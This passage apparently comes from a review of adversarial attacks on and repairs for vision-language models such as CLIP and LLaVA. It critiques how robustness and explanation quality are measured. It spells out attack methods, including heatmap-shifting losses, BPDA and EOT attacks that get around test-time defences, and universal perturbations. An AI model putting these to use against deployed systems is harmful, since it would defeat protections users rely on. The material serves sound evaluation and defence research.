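Many papers score only the explanations that accompany correct answers, which *Harnessing the Power of Multi-Task Pretraining for Ground-Truth Level Natural Language Explanations* (2022) calls "filtered" scores. These are reasonable for comparing models on ordinary inputs, but attacks and repairs change which answers are correct, and therefore which explanations are scored. Suppose a model under attack answers 100 of 1,000 questions correctly, with explanations that average 0.60. A repair restores correct answers to 400 harder questions, with explanations that average 0.45. The filtered score falls from 0.60 to 0.48, even though the repair improved the model. If explanations for wrong answers count as 0, the average over all 1,000 questions rises from 0.06 to 0.24.

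### Explanations of black images

The weakness of resemblance scores is clearest when the model has no picture to explain. In *Probing Vision-Language Understanding through the Visual Entailment Task*, Pitta, Kouwenhoven and Verhoef (2025) tested the 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 Vision on e-SNLI-VE. Each test item pairs a photograph with a statement and includes human explanations, and the model decides whether the photograph supports the statement, contradicts it or leaves it open. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on this task. They also tested the original model with two orderings of the labels in the prompt, first with the real photographs and then with all-black images.

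| Model and images | Label accuracy | BERTScore F1 of explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, real photographs | 83.3% | 89.16% |
| Original, real photographs | 44.5% and 41.3% | 86.59% and 86.86% |
| Original, black images | 36.0% and 36.9% | 87.09% and 87.14% |

Replacing every photograph with a black rectangle slightly raised the explanation score. The model made up visual details to match the statements. For the statement "2 basketball players", it described two people in basketball jerseys, and for one about a man washing dishes, it described a person at a sink. These sentences resemble human explanations because they repeat the statement as if describing a picture.

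Fine-tuning nearly doubled the accuracy but raised BERTScore by less than three points. Pitta and colleagues call the black-image scores comparable to the fine-tuned model's, which is about right given the narrow range. But they report black-image scores only for the original model, so the fine-tuned one may depend more on the image. Each result comes from a single run. The task also helps a model that ignores the image, because the statement supplies most of the words an explanation needs, while an open question such as "What is on the table?" would supply far fewer.

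A BERTScore that returns to its level before an attack would not show that the explanations had recovered, because a model that had stopped using the image could reach the same score. A claim of recovery therefore also needs a baseline score from the repaired model when the image is black or belongs to another question. If that baseline is as high as the score on clean images, the measure can't detect recovery. Yeh and colleagues report drops of a few percent in BLEU-2 and METEOR for their text attack, which are hard to interpret for the same reason.

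Resemblance scores also don't test whether the explanation fits the model's own answer. Given a photograph of a woman and the statement "A woman carrying a stick", Llama answered "contradiction", but its explanation was that the image confirmed the statement. The labels can be wrong too. The dataset labels a photograph of a person on a swing as supporting the statement "a plane is flying". Llama correctly answered that there was no plane, which counts as an error.

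### An attack that moves the heatmap and keeps the answer

For CLIP, which writes no text, the usual explanation is a heatmap of the image regions that match a class description. X-Shift, the attack in *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, exploits the fact that the prediction depends on the classification token's vector, while the heatmap shows the cosine similarity $s_i$ between each patch's vector and a text vector. The attacker picks a misleading text, such as "ground" for a picture of a bench, and minimises

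$$\mathcal{L}_{xai} = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i \in \mathrm{TopK}} s_i + \frac{\alpha}{P-K}\sum_{i \notin \mathrm{TopK}} s_i$$

where P is the number of patches. This raises the similarity of the K best-matching patches to the misleading text and lowers it for the rest. A second term penalises any drop in the probability of the original label. Two more terms sharpen the heatmap and make the misleading text beat the other classes in each patch. The paper calls the attack grey-box, but it needs gradients through the encoder, so in practice the attacker has the weights.

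The table gives the overlap between the most important patches before and after the attack, from 0 (none in common) to 1 (identical). The number after the slash is the cosine similarity between the clean and attacked image vectors.

| Dataset | ViT-B/16 | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.487 / 0.805 | 0.450 / 0.807 | 0.551 / 0.948 |
| Flickr30k | 0.841 / 0.935 | 0.867 / 0.974 | 0.727 / 0.933 |
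| COCO | 0.611 / 0.977 | 0.556 / 0.953 | 0.583 / 0.962 |

The overlap is the number of shared patches divided by the number that appear in either set. An overlap of 0.45 means that 62% of the most important patches stayed the same, and 0.867 means that 93% did. The attack moved a substantial part of the heatmap on ImageNet and COCO but little of it on Flickr30k. Perturbations made on one CLIP model also had some effect on the others, where overlaps ranged from 0.59 to 0.86.

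The evidence that predictions held is weaker than it appears. The largest change in any class probability was 0.004 on ImageNet and 0.000 (rounded) on the other two datasets. But ordinary attacks that did change the label produced largest changes of only 0.0014 to 0.0061, so a small change in probability doesn't show that the label held. The changes are probably this small because the paper's probability formula omits CLIP's temperature. Without it, a class that leads its rival by 0.03 in cosine similarity is only 3% more probable. A direct check on COCO pictures of an airplane and a cat gives better evidence: X-Shift at 4/255 left the label unchanged and reduced the overlap to 0.23 and 0.50. The paper doesn't report how many labels stayed unchanged on the three full datasets.

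An ablation also raises doubts about what moves the heatmap. Removing the heatmap term lowered the overlap from 0.786 to 0.724, which means the heatmap shifted more, although the paper's text describes this shift as the smallest. The term that favours the misleading text in each patch was still present, which may explain the result. A comparison with random noise of the same size would help, because CLIP's heatmaps are unstable even without an attack.

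*Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* leaves testing defences to future work. Accuracy could not measure how well a defence restores explanations. If the attack never changes the label, accuracy is the same before and after it (A0 = A1), so calculating the recovered share would mean dividing by zero. A test would have to compare the repaired model's heatmap of the attacked image with its heatmap of the clean image. It would also have to compare the clean heatmap with the object's location, because a model that always highlights the centre of the picture would pass the first comparison.

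Of the repairs, TGA-ZSR comes closest to addressing this problem because it trains the model to make an attacked image's heatmap match the original one. *Text-Guided Attention is All You Need for Zero-Shot Robustness in Vision-Language Models* shows examples in which attacks that change the label also move the heatmap to the background or another object, or make it vanish. The paper mainly reports accuracy, however. Adding the heatmap-matching term raised average accuracy under attack from 29.5% to 31.7%. This suggests that the term helps predictions, but it doesn't show which parts of an image the repaired model's heatmaps highlight.

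### How adversarial fine-tuning changes heatmaps

Gong, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting the Visual Interpretability of CLIP via Adversarial Fine-Tuning*, measured heatmaps directly, on images that no one had attacked. Their training resembles FARE's, but it charges the attacker a cost h(δ) for the size of the perturbation. To a first approximation, the attacker's best result is then

$$\max_{\delta}\left[\delta^{\top}\omega\nabla_x s(x) - h(\delta)\right] = h^{*}\left(\omega\nabla_x s(x)\right)$$

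where s(x) is the similarity between image and text, averaged over small random noise, and ω is its distance from the original model's similarity. The gradient of s gives the influence of each pixel, which is also what a simple heatmap displays. Gong and colleagues chose h so that the penalty h* is close to the sum of the gradient's absolute values. Training against the attacker therefore pushes most pixels' influence towards zero and leaves a sparse heatmap.

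The test of the maps used 12,419 ImageNet photographs with outlines of the objects. A map scores a hit if its hottest point lies on the object. A second measure is the share of the map's total heat that lies on the object. Each cell gives the result for the original CLIP, then the fine-tuned one.

| Heatmap method | Hottest point on the object | Heat on the object |
|---|---|---|
| Simple gradients | 25.8% / 71.2% | 31.3% / 54.0% |
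| Grad-CAM | 51.0% / 74.0% | 43.7% / 63.8% |
| Grad-ECLIP | 86.6% / 87.4% | 60.5% / 62.8% |

The gain is large for simple gradients and for Grad-CAM, which combines gradients with the activations of a late layer. It almost disappears for Grad-ECLIP, a newer method designed for CLIP. The original model's Grad-ECLIP maps locate the object more often than the fine-tuned model's Grad-CAM maps. Much of the improvement may therefore come from reducing noise in crude heatmap methods rather than from making CLIP rely more on the object.

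FARE has a similar effect, although it was not designed to produce clear heatmaps. In a direct comparison using Grad-CAM heatmaps, the hottest point was on the object in 70.1% of images with FARE and 74.3% with the new method. The benefit for LLaVA is less certain. Gong and colleagues computed LLaVA's attention maps for 144 images and found a hit rate of 5.56% (8 images) with both the original encoder and FARE, and 7.64% (11 images) with their own.

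To test whether a map marks useful pixels, they deleted the pixels it scored highest from every image and retrained a classifier on what was left. Accuracy fell faster with the fine-tuned model's maps, so those maps mark pixels that help identify the class. This test is a closer measure of faithfulness than the hit rate, but the retrained classifier is a different network from CLIP, which may have relied on other pixels.

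The fine-tuned model's maps were also much more stable under random noise. When noise with a standard deviation of 9/255 was added, the structural similarity between the Grad-CAM maps before and after was 70.6% for the original CLIP and 98.6% for the fine-tuned model. Noise of 1/255 lowered the original's similarity to 91.2%. These results suggest that adversarial fine-tuning might weaken an attack like X-Shift, but random noise is a far weaker test than a perturbation chosen to move the map.

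A model can produce clearer heatmaps without much resistance to attacks, so developers can't infer robustness from a clear heatmap. When Gong and colleagues trained at only 1/255, the example heatmaps were much clearer, but accuracy under attack at 4/255 was only 7.1%. Average clean accuracy on 13 unseen datasets fell by 2.8 points, compared with 12.0 points when they trained at 4/255.

Gong and colleagues also tested the heatmaps with 20 people. For each photograph, participants saw four unlabeled Grad-CAM maps, one per class, and chose the map they thought belonged to the correct class. Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

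| CLIP's own prediction | Original CLIP | Fine-tuned CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 73% | 74% |
| Wrong | 40% | 65% |

The fine-tuned maps helped only when the model had made a mistake. Each cell is based on five photographs, so the choice of photographs could account for much of the difference. Participants also tended to pick the sparsest map, and the training produces sparse maps. None of the photographs had been attacked. For written explanations, Jang and colleagues collected human ratings before and after their repair, but their models processed only text. The same design would suit a VQA-NLE model, with people rating its explanations of clean and attacked images before and after the repair, without knowing which was which.

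### Correct predictions without valid evidence

Ordinary fine-tuning, which uses no attacked images, can raise accuracy while the evidence behind correct predictions gets worse. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, fine-tuned four VLMs on four image datasets and compared each heatmap with the location of the object. They count the evidence as valid if at least half of the heat lies on the object, and define

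$$\text{prediction trustworthiness} = \frac{RR}{RR + RW}, \qquad \text{inference reliability} = \frac{RR}{RR + WR}$$

RR is the number of images with a right prediction and valid evidence, RW is the number with a right prediction but invalid evidence, and WR is the number with a wrong prediction despite valid evidence. The table shows averages over all models and datasets.

| Training | Accuracy | Prediction trustworthiness | Inference reliability |
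|---|---|---|---|
| None (zero-shot) | 53.7% | 71.3% | 56.7% |
| New final layer only | 72.5% | 64.8% | 75.7% |
| Fine-tuning with CLIP's original objective | 81.0% | 68.0% | 81.7% |
| Standard fine-tuning | 81.6% | 67.0% | 83.5% |

Every kind of training lowered the average share of correct predictions that had valid evidence. Wang, Li and colleagues suggest that the models learned shortcuts, such as a background that often appears with a class, because the training objective rewards the right label regardless of the evidence. There were exceptions, such as CLIP ViT-B/32 on a dataset of bird species, where standard fine-tuning raised the share from 30.6% to 55.4%.

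For CLIP ViT-B/16 on ImageNet, standard fine-tuning raised accuracy from 63.3% to 81.2% and lowered trustworthiness from 87.1% to 83.0%. Multiplying these figures shows that the share of all images with both a right prediction and valid evidence rose from 55% to 67%, while the share with a right prediction and invalid evidence rose from 8% to 14%. As with filtered explanation scores, the two trustworthiness figures cover different sets of correctly labeled images. Trustworthiness may have fallen because the newly correct images are harder, with small or partly hidden objects. Comparing only the images that both models label correctly would show whether fine-tuning changed the heatmaps.

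The results also depend on how the researchers mark the object and produce the heatmap. ImageNet provides boxes around objects, which include some background, whereas the bird dataset provides exact outlines. This may partly explain why zero-shot CLIP ViT-B/16 has a trustworthiness of 87.1% on ImageNet and 29.4% on birds. When Wang, Li and colleagues switched to a simpler heatmap method for CLIP ViT-B/32 on ImageNet, the zero-shot figure dropped from 89.4% to 74.8%, although the model and its predictions were the same. Standard fine-tuning lowered the figure by 3.1 points with the original method and by 9.0 points with the simpler one. They explicitly exclude faithfulness from their study, so "valid evidence" here means that the heatmap lies on the object, whether or not the model used the object to make its prediction.

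## Tests in which the attacker knows about the repair

Most recovery figures for test-time defences come from attacks planned against an undefended model. Such a figure is an upper bound, since a better attack can only lower it. With f for the whole defended system, the accuracy that a perfect attacker would leave is

$$A_{worst} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathbb{1}\left[f(x_i+\delta) = y_i\right]$$

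where the bracket counts 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If two attacks each leave 50% accuracy but fail on different images, an attacker who tries both leaves less than 50%.

Measured accuracy under attack can be very far from the true worst-case accuracy. At a budget of 127.5/255, an attacker can move every colour value to the middle of its range and turn any photograph into the same grey rectangle. No model can then do better than guessing, which gives 10% on CIFAR-10. Yet Su and Balogh measured 98% for ATAC on CIFAR-10 at that budget, because their attack followed CLIP's gradient and never produced the grey image.

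### How a defence can hide its gradients

PGD needs a useful gradient through every step between the pixels and the answer, and some defences contain steps that don't provide one. Rounding each colour value to a multiple of 16, for example, has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so PGD makes no progress, although a perturbation could still push many values across a rounding boundary. Random noise gives a different gradient on every run. A long chain of denoising steps can make the gradient too small or too large to use. The harmful perturbations may still exist, but the usual search no longer finds them.

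Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) called these effects obfuscated gradients, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, and described ways around them. If a step has no useful gradient, the attacker runs the real step forwards but substitutes a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. This is backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. If the defence $g_r$ depends on a random draw r, the attacker averages over several draws:

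$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_r\left[L(f(g_r(x)), y)\right] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \nabla_x L(f(g_{r_k}(x)), y)$$

Researchers call the averaging expectation over transformation (EOT).

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from one 2018 conference and found that seven relied on hidden gradients. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. One of the seven was PixelDefend, an early purification method. Its developers had claimed 46% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images, but the informed attack reduced this to 9%.

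Later developers began to include adaptive attacks in their own papers, but these tests were not always strong enough. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports successful attacks on thirteen published defences whose developers had already attempted such tests. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) examines defences that run an optimisation at test time, and finds that none significantly improved on the fixed model underneath and some weakened it. For diffusion purification, *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) reports that DiffPure's accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images was about 47%, compared with the roughly 71% reported earlier. These studies tested image classifiers rather than VLMs, but TTC, ATAC and DiffCAP belong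 to the same families of methods.

### What remained of the defences for VLMs

The table sets out what the attacker knew in each defence's ordinary tests, and what an informed attack left where there is a result.

| Defence | Attacker's knowledge in the ordinary test | Result of the ordinary test | Result of an informed attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTC | CLIP's weights and gradients, but not the counterattack | 20.6% at 4/255, 16 datasets | 1.1% at 4/255, six datasets |
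| ATAC | CLIP's weights and gradients, but not the correction | 80.9% at 4/255, 13 datasets | 7.7% at 4/255, six datasets |
| DiffCAP | LLaVA's gradients, but not the purification | 123.4 CIDEr at 8/255, COCO | 114.9 CIDEr at 8/255, COCO |
| R-TPT | CLIP's weights and gradients | 33.1% at 4/255, 13 datasets | – |
| CLIPure | CLIP's gradients, but not the purification | 80.1% at 4/255, Caltech101 | – |
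| ReACT-CLIP | CLIP's weights and gradients, but not the correction | 61.0% at 4/255, 12 datasets | – |
| BaP | Weights and gradients, as PGD requires | 54.9% at 1/255, 16 datasets | – |

The last four results come from standard attacks, so they say little about an opponent who plans for the defence.

*CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* states that TTC's attacker has access to the weights and gradients "but not to the test-time operations made by the end user." Its appendix describes how an informed attacker could approximate the counterattack by a single gradient step, insert that step into the loss, and run PGD on the result, but it gives no accuracy for this attack. Su and Balogh, a separate group, reported TTC's accuracy under such an attack when they tested both TTC and their own method, ATAC.

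ATAC shows what such an attack involves. It corrects an image's vector only if c, the agreement between the shifts of the transformed copies, exceeds 0.85. This is an all-or-nothing rule, so it has no useful gradient. The attacker replaces it with a smooth switch

$$g = \frac{1}{1+e^{-40(c-0.85)}}$$

which is 0.12 at c = 0.80 and 0.88 at c = 0.90. PGD can then optimise the perturbation through the whole defence. Su and Balogh tried two strategies. The "lure" attack raises c, so that the correction switches on, and at the same time looks for a perturbation that makes the *corrected* vector wrong. The "avoid" attack tries to fool plain CLIP while keeping c low, so that the correction never starts.

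The averages below are calculated from the results for each dataset, because the paper's printed averages differ from the calculated ones by up to three points. CLIP's clean accuracy on these six datasets is 60.3%.

| Attack at 4/255 | TTC | Recovered share | ATAC | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD | 16.5% | 27% | 79.7% | 132% |
| Avoid | 2.4% | 4% | 24.6% | 41% |
| Lure | 1.1% | 2% | 7.7% | 13% |

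Su and Balogh gave TTC a counterattack budget of 2/255 in the informed test and 4/255 in the ordinary one, so the smaller budget may explain part of its drop in accuracy. The informed results are all multiples of 1/240, which suggests 240 images per dataset. With so few images, chance could affect the result on a single dataset, but it would not explain drops this large. The 7.7% accuracy is still an upper bound, because the attack took only ten steps and an attacker can use whichever strategy works on a given image.

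Su and Balogh count the extra time an attacker needs as a further benefit of ATAC, since an informed attack takes 0.65 seconds per image, compared with 0.15 for TTC. That difference seems unlikely to deter an attacker.

The avoid strategy does surprisingly badly, given that plain CLIP has no resistance once the correction is off. Su and Balogh argue that the attack's two objectives conflict, because pushing the vector away from the right label makes the shifts agree. The weighting may also contribute. The score c cannot exceed 1, whereas CLIP's classification loss can reach 10 when a wrong class leads by only 0.1 in cosine similarity, so the goal of keeping c low may have had little influence on the attack.

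Even so, 7.7% is close to the result of retraining in the same paper. On the same six datasets, the best of the paper's fine-tuned encoders, PMG-AFT, had 7.6% accuracy under ordinary PGD. Its clean accuracy was 34.1%, compared with 57.3% for ATAC. But those encoders were trained on Tiny-ImageNet, a small dataset of small images, and encoders trained on the full ImageNet do much better.

### DiffCAP's informed attack

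Fu and colleagues tested DiffCAP at 8/255 with both techniques described above. For BPDA, they ran the real purification in the forward pass but computed the gradient as if purification left the input unchanged. For EOT, they averaged this gradient over three runs. The recovered share is based on the score under whichever informed attack did more damage, and on the undefended model's scores on the same samples, both clean and under the standard attack.

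| Model and dataset | Clean, with DiffCAP | Standard attack | BPDA | BPDA with EOT | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo, COCO | 92.4 | 91.1 | 79.9 | 83.4 | 88% |
| OpenFlamingo, Flickr30k | 62.7 | 60.5 | 50.6 | 56.5 | 77% |
| OpenFlamingo, TextVQA | 18.6 | 17.6 | 18.2 | 16.0 | 68% |
| OpenFlamingo, VQAv2 | 47.1 | 44.6 | 44.5 | 39.5 | 82% |
| LLaVA, COCO | 122.2 | 123.4 | 115.9 | 114.9 | 90% |
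| LLaVA, Flickr30k | 78.0 | 76.2 | 73.4 | 74.6 | 89% |
| LLaVA, TextVQA | 25.1 | 22.7 | 24.3 | 21.7 | 48% |
| LLaVA, VQAv2 | 69.9 | 67.5 | 65.4 | 66.9 | 83% |

If these results were confirmed, DiffCAP would far outperform every other repair against an informed attacker. But the attack used only 100 images per dataset and 50 steps, half as many as in the main tests. Its results are also erratic. Averaging over the noise should help the attacker, but in four of the eight rows it did less damage than BPDA alone. On TextVQA, BPDA alone did less damage than the attack that ignored DiffCAP. Some of this is chance, given only 100 images per dataset.

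The scores Fu and colleagues report for the informed attacks without DiffCAP are more telling. Under BPDA on COCO, LLaVA scored 115.9 with purification and 21.9 without it. The perturbations were meant for the purified system but seem to have worked mainly on the unprotected one. We would expect this if the approximate gradient kept leading the attack to patterns that the diffusion model then removed. An attacker with the true gradient would look for patterns that survive purification.

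Fu and colleagues attribute the resistance to the way DiffCAP adapts the amount of noise to each image, which they say defeats simple gradient approximations. But gradients that were hard to approximate also misled earlier evaluations. They also describe such attacks as prohibitively slow. The computation may be manageable here, because DiffCAP denoises in steps of 0.015, and its minimum diffusion time of 0.04 for strong attacks needs only about three steps. Computing an exact gradient through three passes of a network is demanding but feasible. Lee and Kim's results for DiffPure make it likely that a more thorough attack would lower DiffCAP's scores, though by how much is unknown.

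### When attacked accuracy exceeds clean accuracy

On most datasets, ATAC is more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones. An attacker can always leave an image unchanged, so this result shows that the attack was not aimed at the system being tested.

As described earlier, Su and Balogh argue that PGD leaves a trace of the true label, which ATAC uses to recover it. Their appendix contains more evidence for this, which they do not discuss. AutoAttack normally skips images that the model already gets wrong, so it leaves no trace on them. On six datasets where ATAC scored 81.4% under PGD at 4/255, it scored 60.2% under AutoAttack, almost exactly CLIP's clean accuracy of 60.8%. The extra 21 points under PGD seem to come from images that CLIP misclassifies even without an attack.

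Even so, the 60.2% does not measure recovery alone. For an image that CLIP had classified correctly, following the trace back and restoring CLIP's original answer lead to the same label, so the score doesn't show which happened. The same applies to ReACT-CLIP's scores, because Malik and colleagues attacked only images that CLIP had classified correctly.

A simple control would test whether the defence gets its answer from the attack rather than from the image. The attack would use a randomly chosen wrong label in place of the true one, so that PGD pushes the vector for a photograph of a dog away from, say, "violin". If the defence then answered "violin" more often than chance, it would be inferring the label from the attack.

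### When a stronger attack does less damage

ReACT-CLIP's accuracy rose with the attacker's budget under a longer attack, a sign that the attacks at the larger budgets were too weak. ATAC's results have the same flaw. Under the Carlini-Wagner attack, another gradient-based search, its accuracy averages 55.3% at 1/255 and 78.6% at 4/255. An attacker with a budget of 4/255 can also use any perturbation allowed at 1/255, so the second figure is at least 23 points too high.

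ReACT-CLIP corrects an image only if the sum of two measures reaches a threshold. Malik and colleagues report that weakly attacked images overlap with clean ones on the first measure, which suggests that an informed attacker might start with a weak attack. If the attacker stopped at the first wrong answer and kept the sum below the threshold, the image would go uncorrected, as it would in ordinary CLIP.

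R-Adapt+ shows a different version of the problem, because it scores higher under the attack that should be stronger. At 4/255, it scores 53.5% under PGD and 57.2% under AutoAttack's improved PGD, which Croce and Hein designed to be the stronger of the two. An attacker can choose the more effective method, so 53.5% is the better estimate, and it reduces R-Adapt+'s recovered share from 82% to about 77%. The larger concern is that the improved PGD produced all the other figures in that comparison, and the reversal suggests that they may also be too high.

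The same paper's results for FARE strengthen this doubt. Its attack lowered FARE's score by only 3.4 points, compared with 28.7 points in tests by FARE's developers, Schlarmann and colleagues. The encoders and test datasets differ, which could account for a few points in either direction. Nie and colleagues also used only the cross-entropy loss, without the targeted attack that Schlarmann and colleagues added.

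But the loss function alone is unlikely to explain so large a difference. In *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, plain ten-step PGD with the same kind of loss reduced a FARE encoder's accuracy from 46.2% to 3.7% at 4/255. That encoder was trained on Tiny-ImageNet and was probably weaker to begin with. Still, the result shows that a cross-entropy attack can work against FARE, which makes a drop of only 3.4 points even more surprising.

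Scores can stay nearly flat under attack when researchers compute perturbations on ordinary CLIP and replay them on a retrained model. In Schlarmann and colleagues' replay test with LLaVA, FARE's caption score under attack was no lower than its clean score. It is impossible to tell from the scores whether something similar happened in Nie and colleagues' tests, because a numerical problem in the attack could produce the same pattern.

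Their filter results also suggest that the reported accuracy is too high. A slight blur alone in front of ordinary CLIP kept 57.5% accuracy on Caltech256 at 4/255, although undefended CLIP fails at 1/255. A blur has a simple, exact gradient and lets broad patterns through, so PGD computed through it should find a harmful broad pattern for most images. Unless someone confirms the result with the project's code, Schlarmann and colleagues' 32.4% is the safer figure for FARE, and the recovered shares of all the R-Adapt variants are best read as upper bounds.

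### If the attacker does not know

Defenders reply that few real attackers know this much, which is a fair description of some threats. An operator does not have to disclose that images pass through a diffusion model, and someone who spreads perturbed pictures across the internet cannot tailor them to every system that will process them.

Keeping the choice of defence secret offers little protection, because CLIP's weights are public, and so is the code for TTC, DiffCAP and ReACT-CLIP. An attacker who doesn't know which defence an operator uses can optimise one perturbation against several, much as EOT averages over random draws. The same approach works against repairs that change the question. Xu and colleagues' main tests of PDA fitted each perturbation to one wording, but an attacker could average over many. Relying on a secret setting, such as the phrase behind BaP's backdoor, is easier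 to justify than relying on a secret method, but showing that it helps requires testing against an attacker who knows everything about the method except the setting.

The reply is valid for claims that state their conditions. DiffCAP removes most of the effect of perturbations made for undefended LLaVA, which is true and useful whatever an informed attacker could do. The reply does not justify ATAC's recovered shares above 100%, because an attacker who does not know about ATAC but stops at the first wrong answer already does much better. It does not justify Nie and colleagues' figures for FARE either, because retraining is meant to resist an attacker who has the new weights, and Schlarmann and colleagues tested it against such an attacker.

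A developer can also rely less on secrecy by adding a test-time defence to a retrained encoder. In *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, adding TTC raised accuracy at 1/255 from 20.0% to 33.9% for FARE, from 26.5% to 29.1% for TeCoA, and from 28.8% to 30.8% for PMG-AFT, while lowering clean accuracy by about a point or less. The attacker had the retrained weights but didn't know about TTC. If that attacker learned of it, the extra 13.9 points for FARE could disappear, but most of the original 20.0% would probably remain. This isn't certain, because Croce, Gowal and colleagues found test-time defences that left the underlying model weaker than before.

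## Comparisons across types of attack

A repair that withstands an informed attacker may still fail against a different kind of attack. Protection is guaranteed to carry over only when the new attack is a special case of the old one. For example, an encoder that no perturbation up to 8/255 can fool is also safe at 4/255. Its safety at 16/255, or against a sticker placed on the object, needs a separate test, and researchers have run few such tests.

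### A larger pixel budget

Nie and colleagues tested R-Adapt+ against V-Attack, which is designed to make a model misidentify a single object in an image. They ran the attack for 300 steps on each of 300 COCO photographs, with a perturbation budget of 16/255, and asked three questions about each photograph. A caption or answer counted as correct if it identified the original object. Each cell gives the clean score and then the attacked score, in percent, and the recovered shares are calculated from these scores.

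| Model | Budget used to train R-Adapt+ | Captions | Recovered share | Questions | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | No repair | 100.0 / 21.3 | – | 100.0 / 22.6 | – |
| LLaVA | 4/255 | 100.0 / 38.7 | 22% | 100.0 / 36.3 | 18% |
| LLaVA | 8/255 | 100.0 / 64.3 | 55% | 98.7 / 61.9 | 51% |
| LLaVA | 16/255 | 99.3 / 85.3 | 81% | 98.3 / 79.4 | 73% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | No repair | 100.0 / 28.7 | – | 100.0 / 37.9 | – |
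| Qwen3-VL-8B | 4/255 | 100.0 / 76.7 | 67% | 100.0 / 73.8 | 58% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 8/255 | 100.0 / 73.3 | 63% | 99.3 / 71.3 | 54% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 16/255 | 100.0 / 75.3 | 65% | 98.3 / 72.4 | 56% |

On LLaVA, the repair works poorly against attacks with a larger budget than it was trained on. The version trained at 4/255 recovers about a fifth of the loss, while the version trained at 16/255 recovers about three quarters. On Qwen3-VL, which has a different type of image encoder, the training budget makes no clear difference. The three caption scores lie within 3.4 points of each other, and each score has a sampling error of about 2.5 points with 300 images. All three versions blur the image in the same way, so the blur may account for most of the recovery on Qwen3-VL. Testing the blur without the trained anchor would settle this.

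The clean scores measure only whether the model names the test objects, so the rest of a caption could become worse without affecting them. LLaVA answers only 74.5% of ordinary VQAv2 questions correctly, so a clean score of 100% suggests that the test uses objects the undefended model already names. A drop to 98.3% then means that the repaired model still names nearly all of those objects.

V-Attack is also weaker than its budget suggests. Under it, undefended LLaVA is still correct on more than a fifth of the images and questions, whereas the attacks of Schlarmann and colleagues reduced accuracy on VQAv2 to 0.0% at 4/255. Nie and colleagues do not state whether they computed the perturbations through R-Adapt+. If they used the undefended model, the recovered shares measure recovery against an attacker who does not know about the repair.

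### Different searches within the same budget

Two attacks with the same budget can find different perturbations. Nie and colleagues ran six attacks with a budget of 4/255 and averaged the accuracy over their 16 classification datasets. DLR here refers to AutoAttack's improved version of PGD with a loss whose gradient does not vanish when the model is very confident.

| Attack | Original CLIP | FARE | R-Adapt+ |
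|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.8% | 56.2% | 67.0% |
| PGD | 0.0% | 53.7% | 53.5% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.0% | 54.5% | 59.4% |
| Improved PGD, cross-entropy | 0.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% |
| Improved PGD, DLR | 0.0% | 54.2% | 59.2% |
| FAB | 27.7% | 54.8% | 62.4% |
| Square Attack | 17.6% | 54.5% | 63.3% |

Both repairs hold up under every attack, but the last two rows add little evidence because FAB and Square Attack fail to fool even undefended CLIP on many images where the other attacks succeed. Square Attack uses only the model's outputs, so it might do more damage than the gradient-based attacks if hidden gradients were protecting R-Adapt+. It did less, but it is too weak to rule out hidden gradients, since it leaves even undefended CLIP with 17.6% accuracy.

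Nie and colleagues report each attack separately, so R-Adapt+'s accuracy against all six together could be lower than 53.5%. The doubts about FARE's nearly flat scores also apply to all these searches.

### One perturbation for every image

The attacks described so far compute a new perturbation for each image. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that an attacker computes once and can add to any image. *One Perturbation is Enough* (Fang, Kong and colleagues, 2024) presents such an attack, C-PGC, for models that match images and text. It adds one pattern of at most 12/255 to every image and puts one fixed word into every caption. In the paper's examples the word is "luckily", which replaces "safely" in a caption about a mountain climber.

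C-PGC uses the models' own training method against them. A generator network produces the pattern, and its training pushes each attacked image away from its true captions and towards captions that are very unlike it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{CL} = \log \frac{\sum_{i,j} s(v_i+\delta_v,\, t_j)}{\sum_{i,j} s(v_i+\delta_v,\, t_j) + \sum_{i,k} s(v_i+\delta_v,\, t'_k)}$$

Here $v_i$ are resized and slightly noisy copies of the image, $\delta_v$ is the universal pattern, $t_j$ are the true captions and $t'_k$ are the dissimilar ones. The score s grows with the cosine similarity of image and text. Minimising the loss makes the true captions' share of the total score as small as possible. A second term pushes the image's vector away from its original position.

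Fang and colleagues computed the perturbation on ALBEF and tested it on five other models, applying several repairs to the input. The table shows how often the attack made a model rank a wrong caption first, as a percentage of the Flickr30k images that the model originally matched correctly. NRP is a network trained to remove perturbations, and LanguageTool is a program that corrects text.

| Model | No repair | Averaging filter | JPEG | DiffPure | NRP | NRP and LanguageTool |
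|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF | 90.1 | 29.1 | 59.3 | 64.3 | 32.3 | 29.1 |
| TCL | 62.1 | 29.6 | 42.3 | 65.2 | 20.2 | 21.3 |
| X-VLM | 20.5 | 17.9 | 21.7 | 66.1 | 14.6 | 15.6 |
| BLIP | 44.8 | 27.6 | 37.0 | 70.5 | 30.3 | 28.2 |
| CLIP (transformer) | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.3 | 78.1 | 48.4 | 47.2 |
| CLIP (convolutional) | 54.4 | 49.7 | 53.5 | 82.3 | 59.7 | 56.8 |

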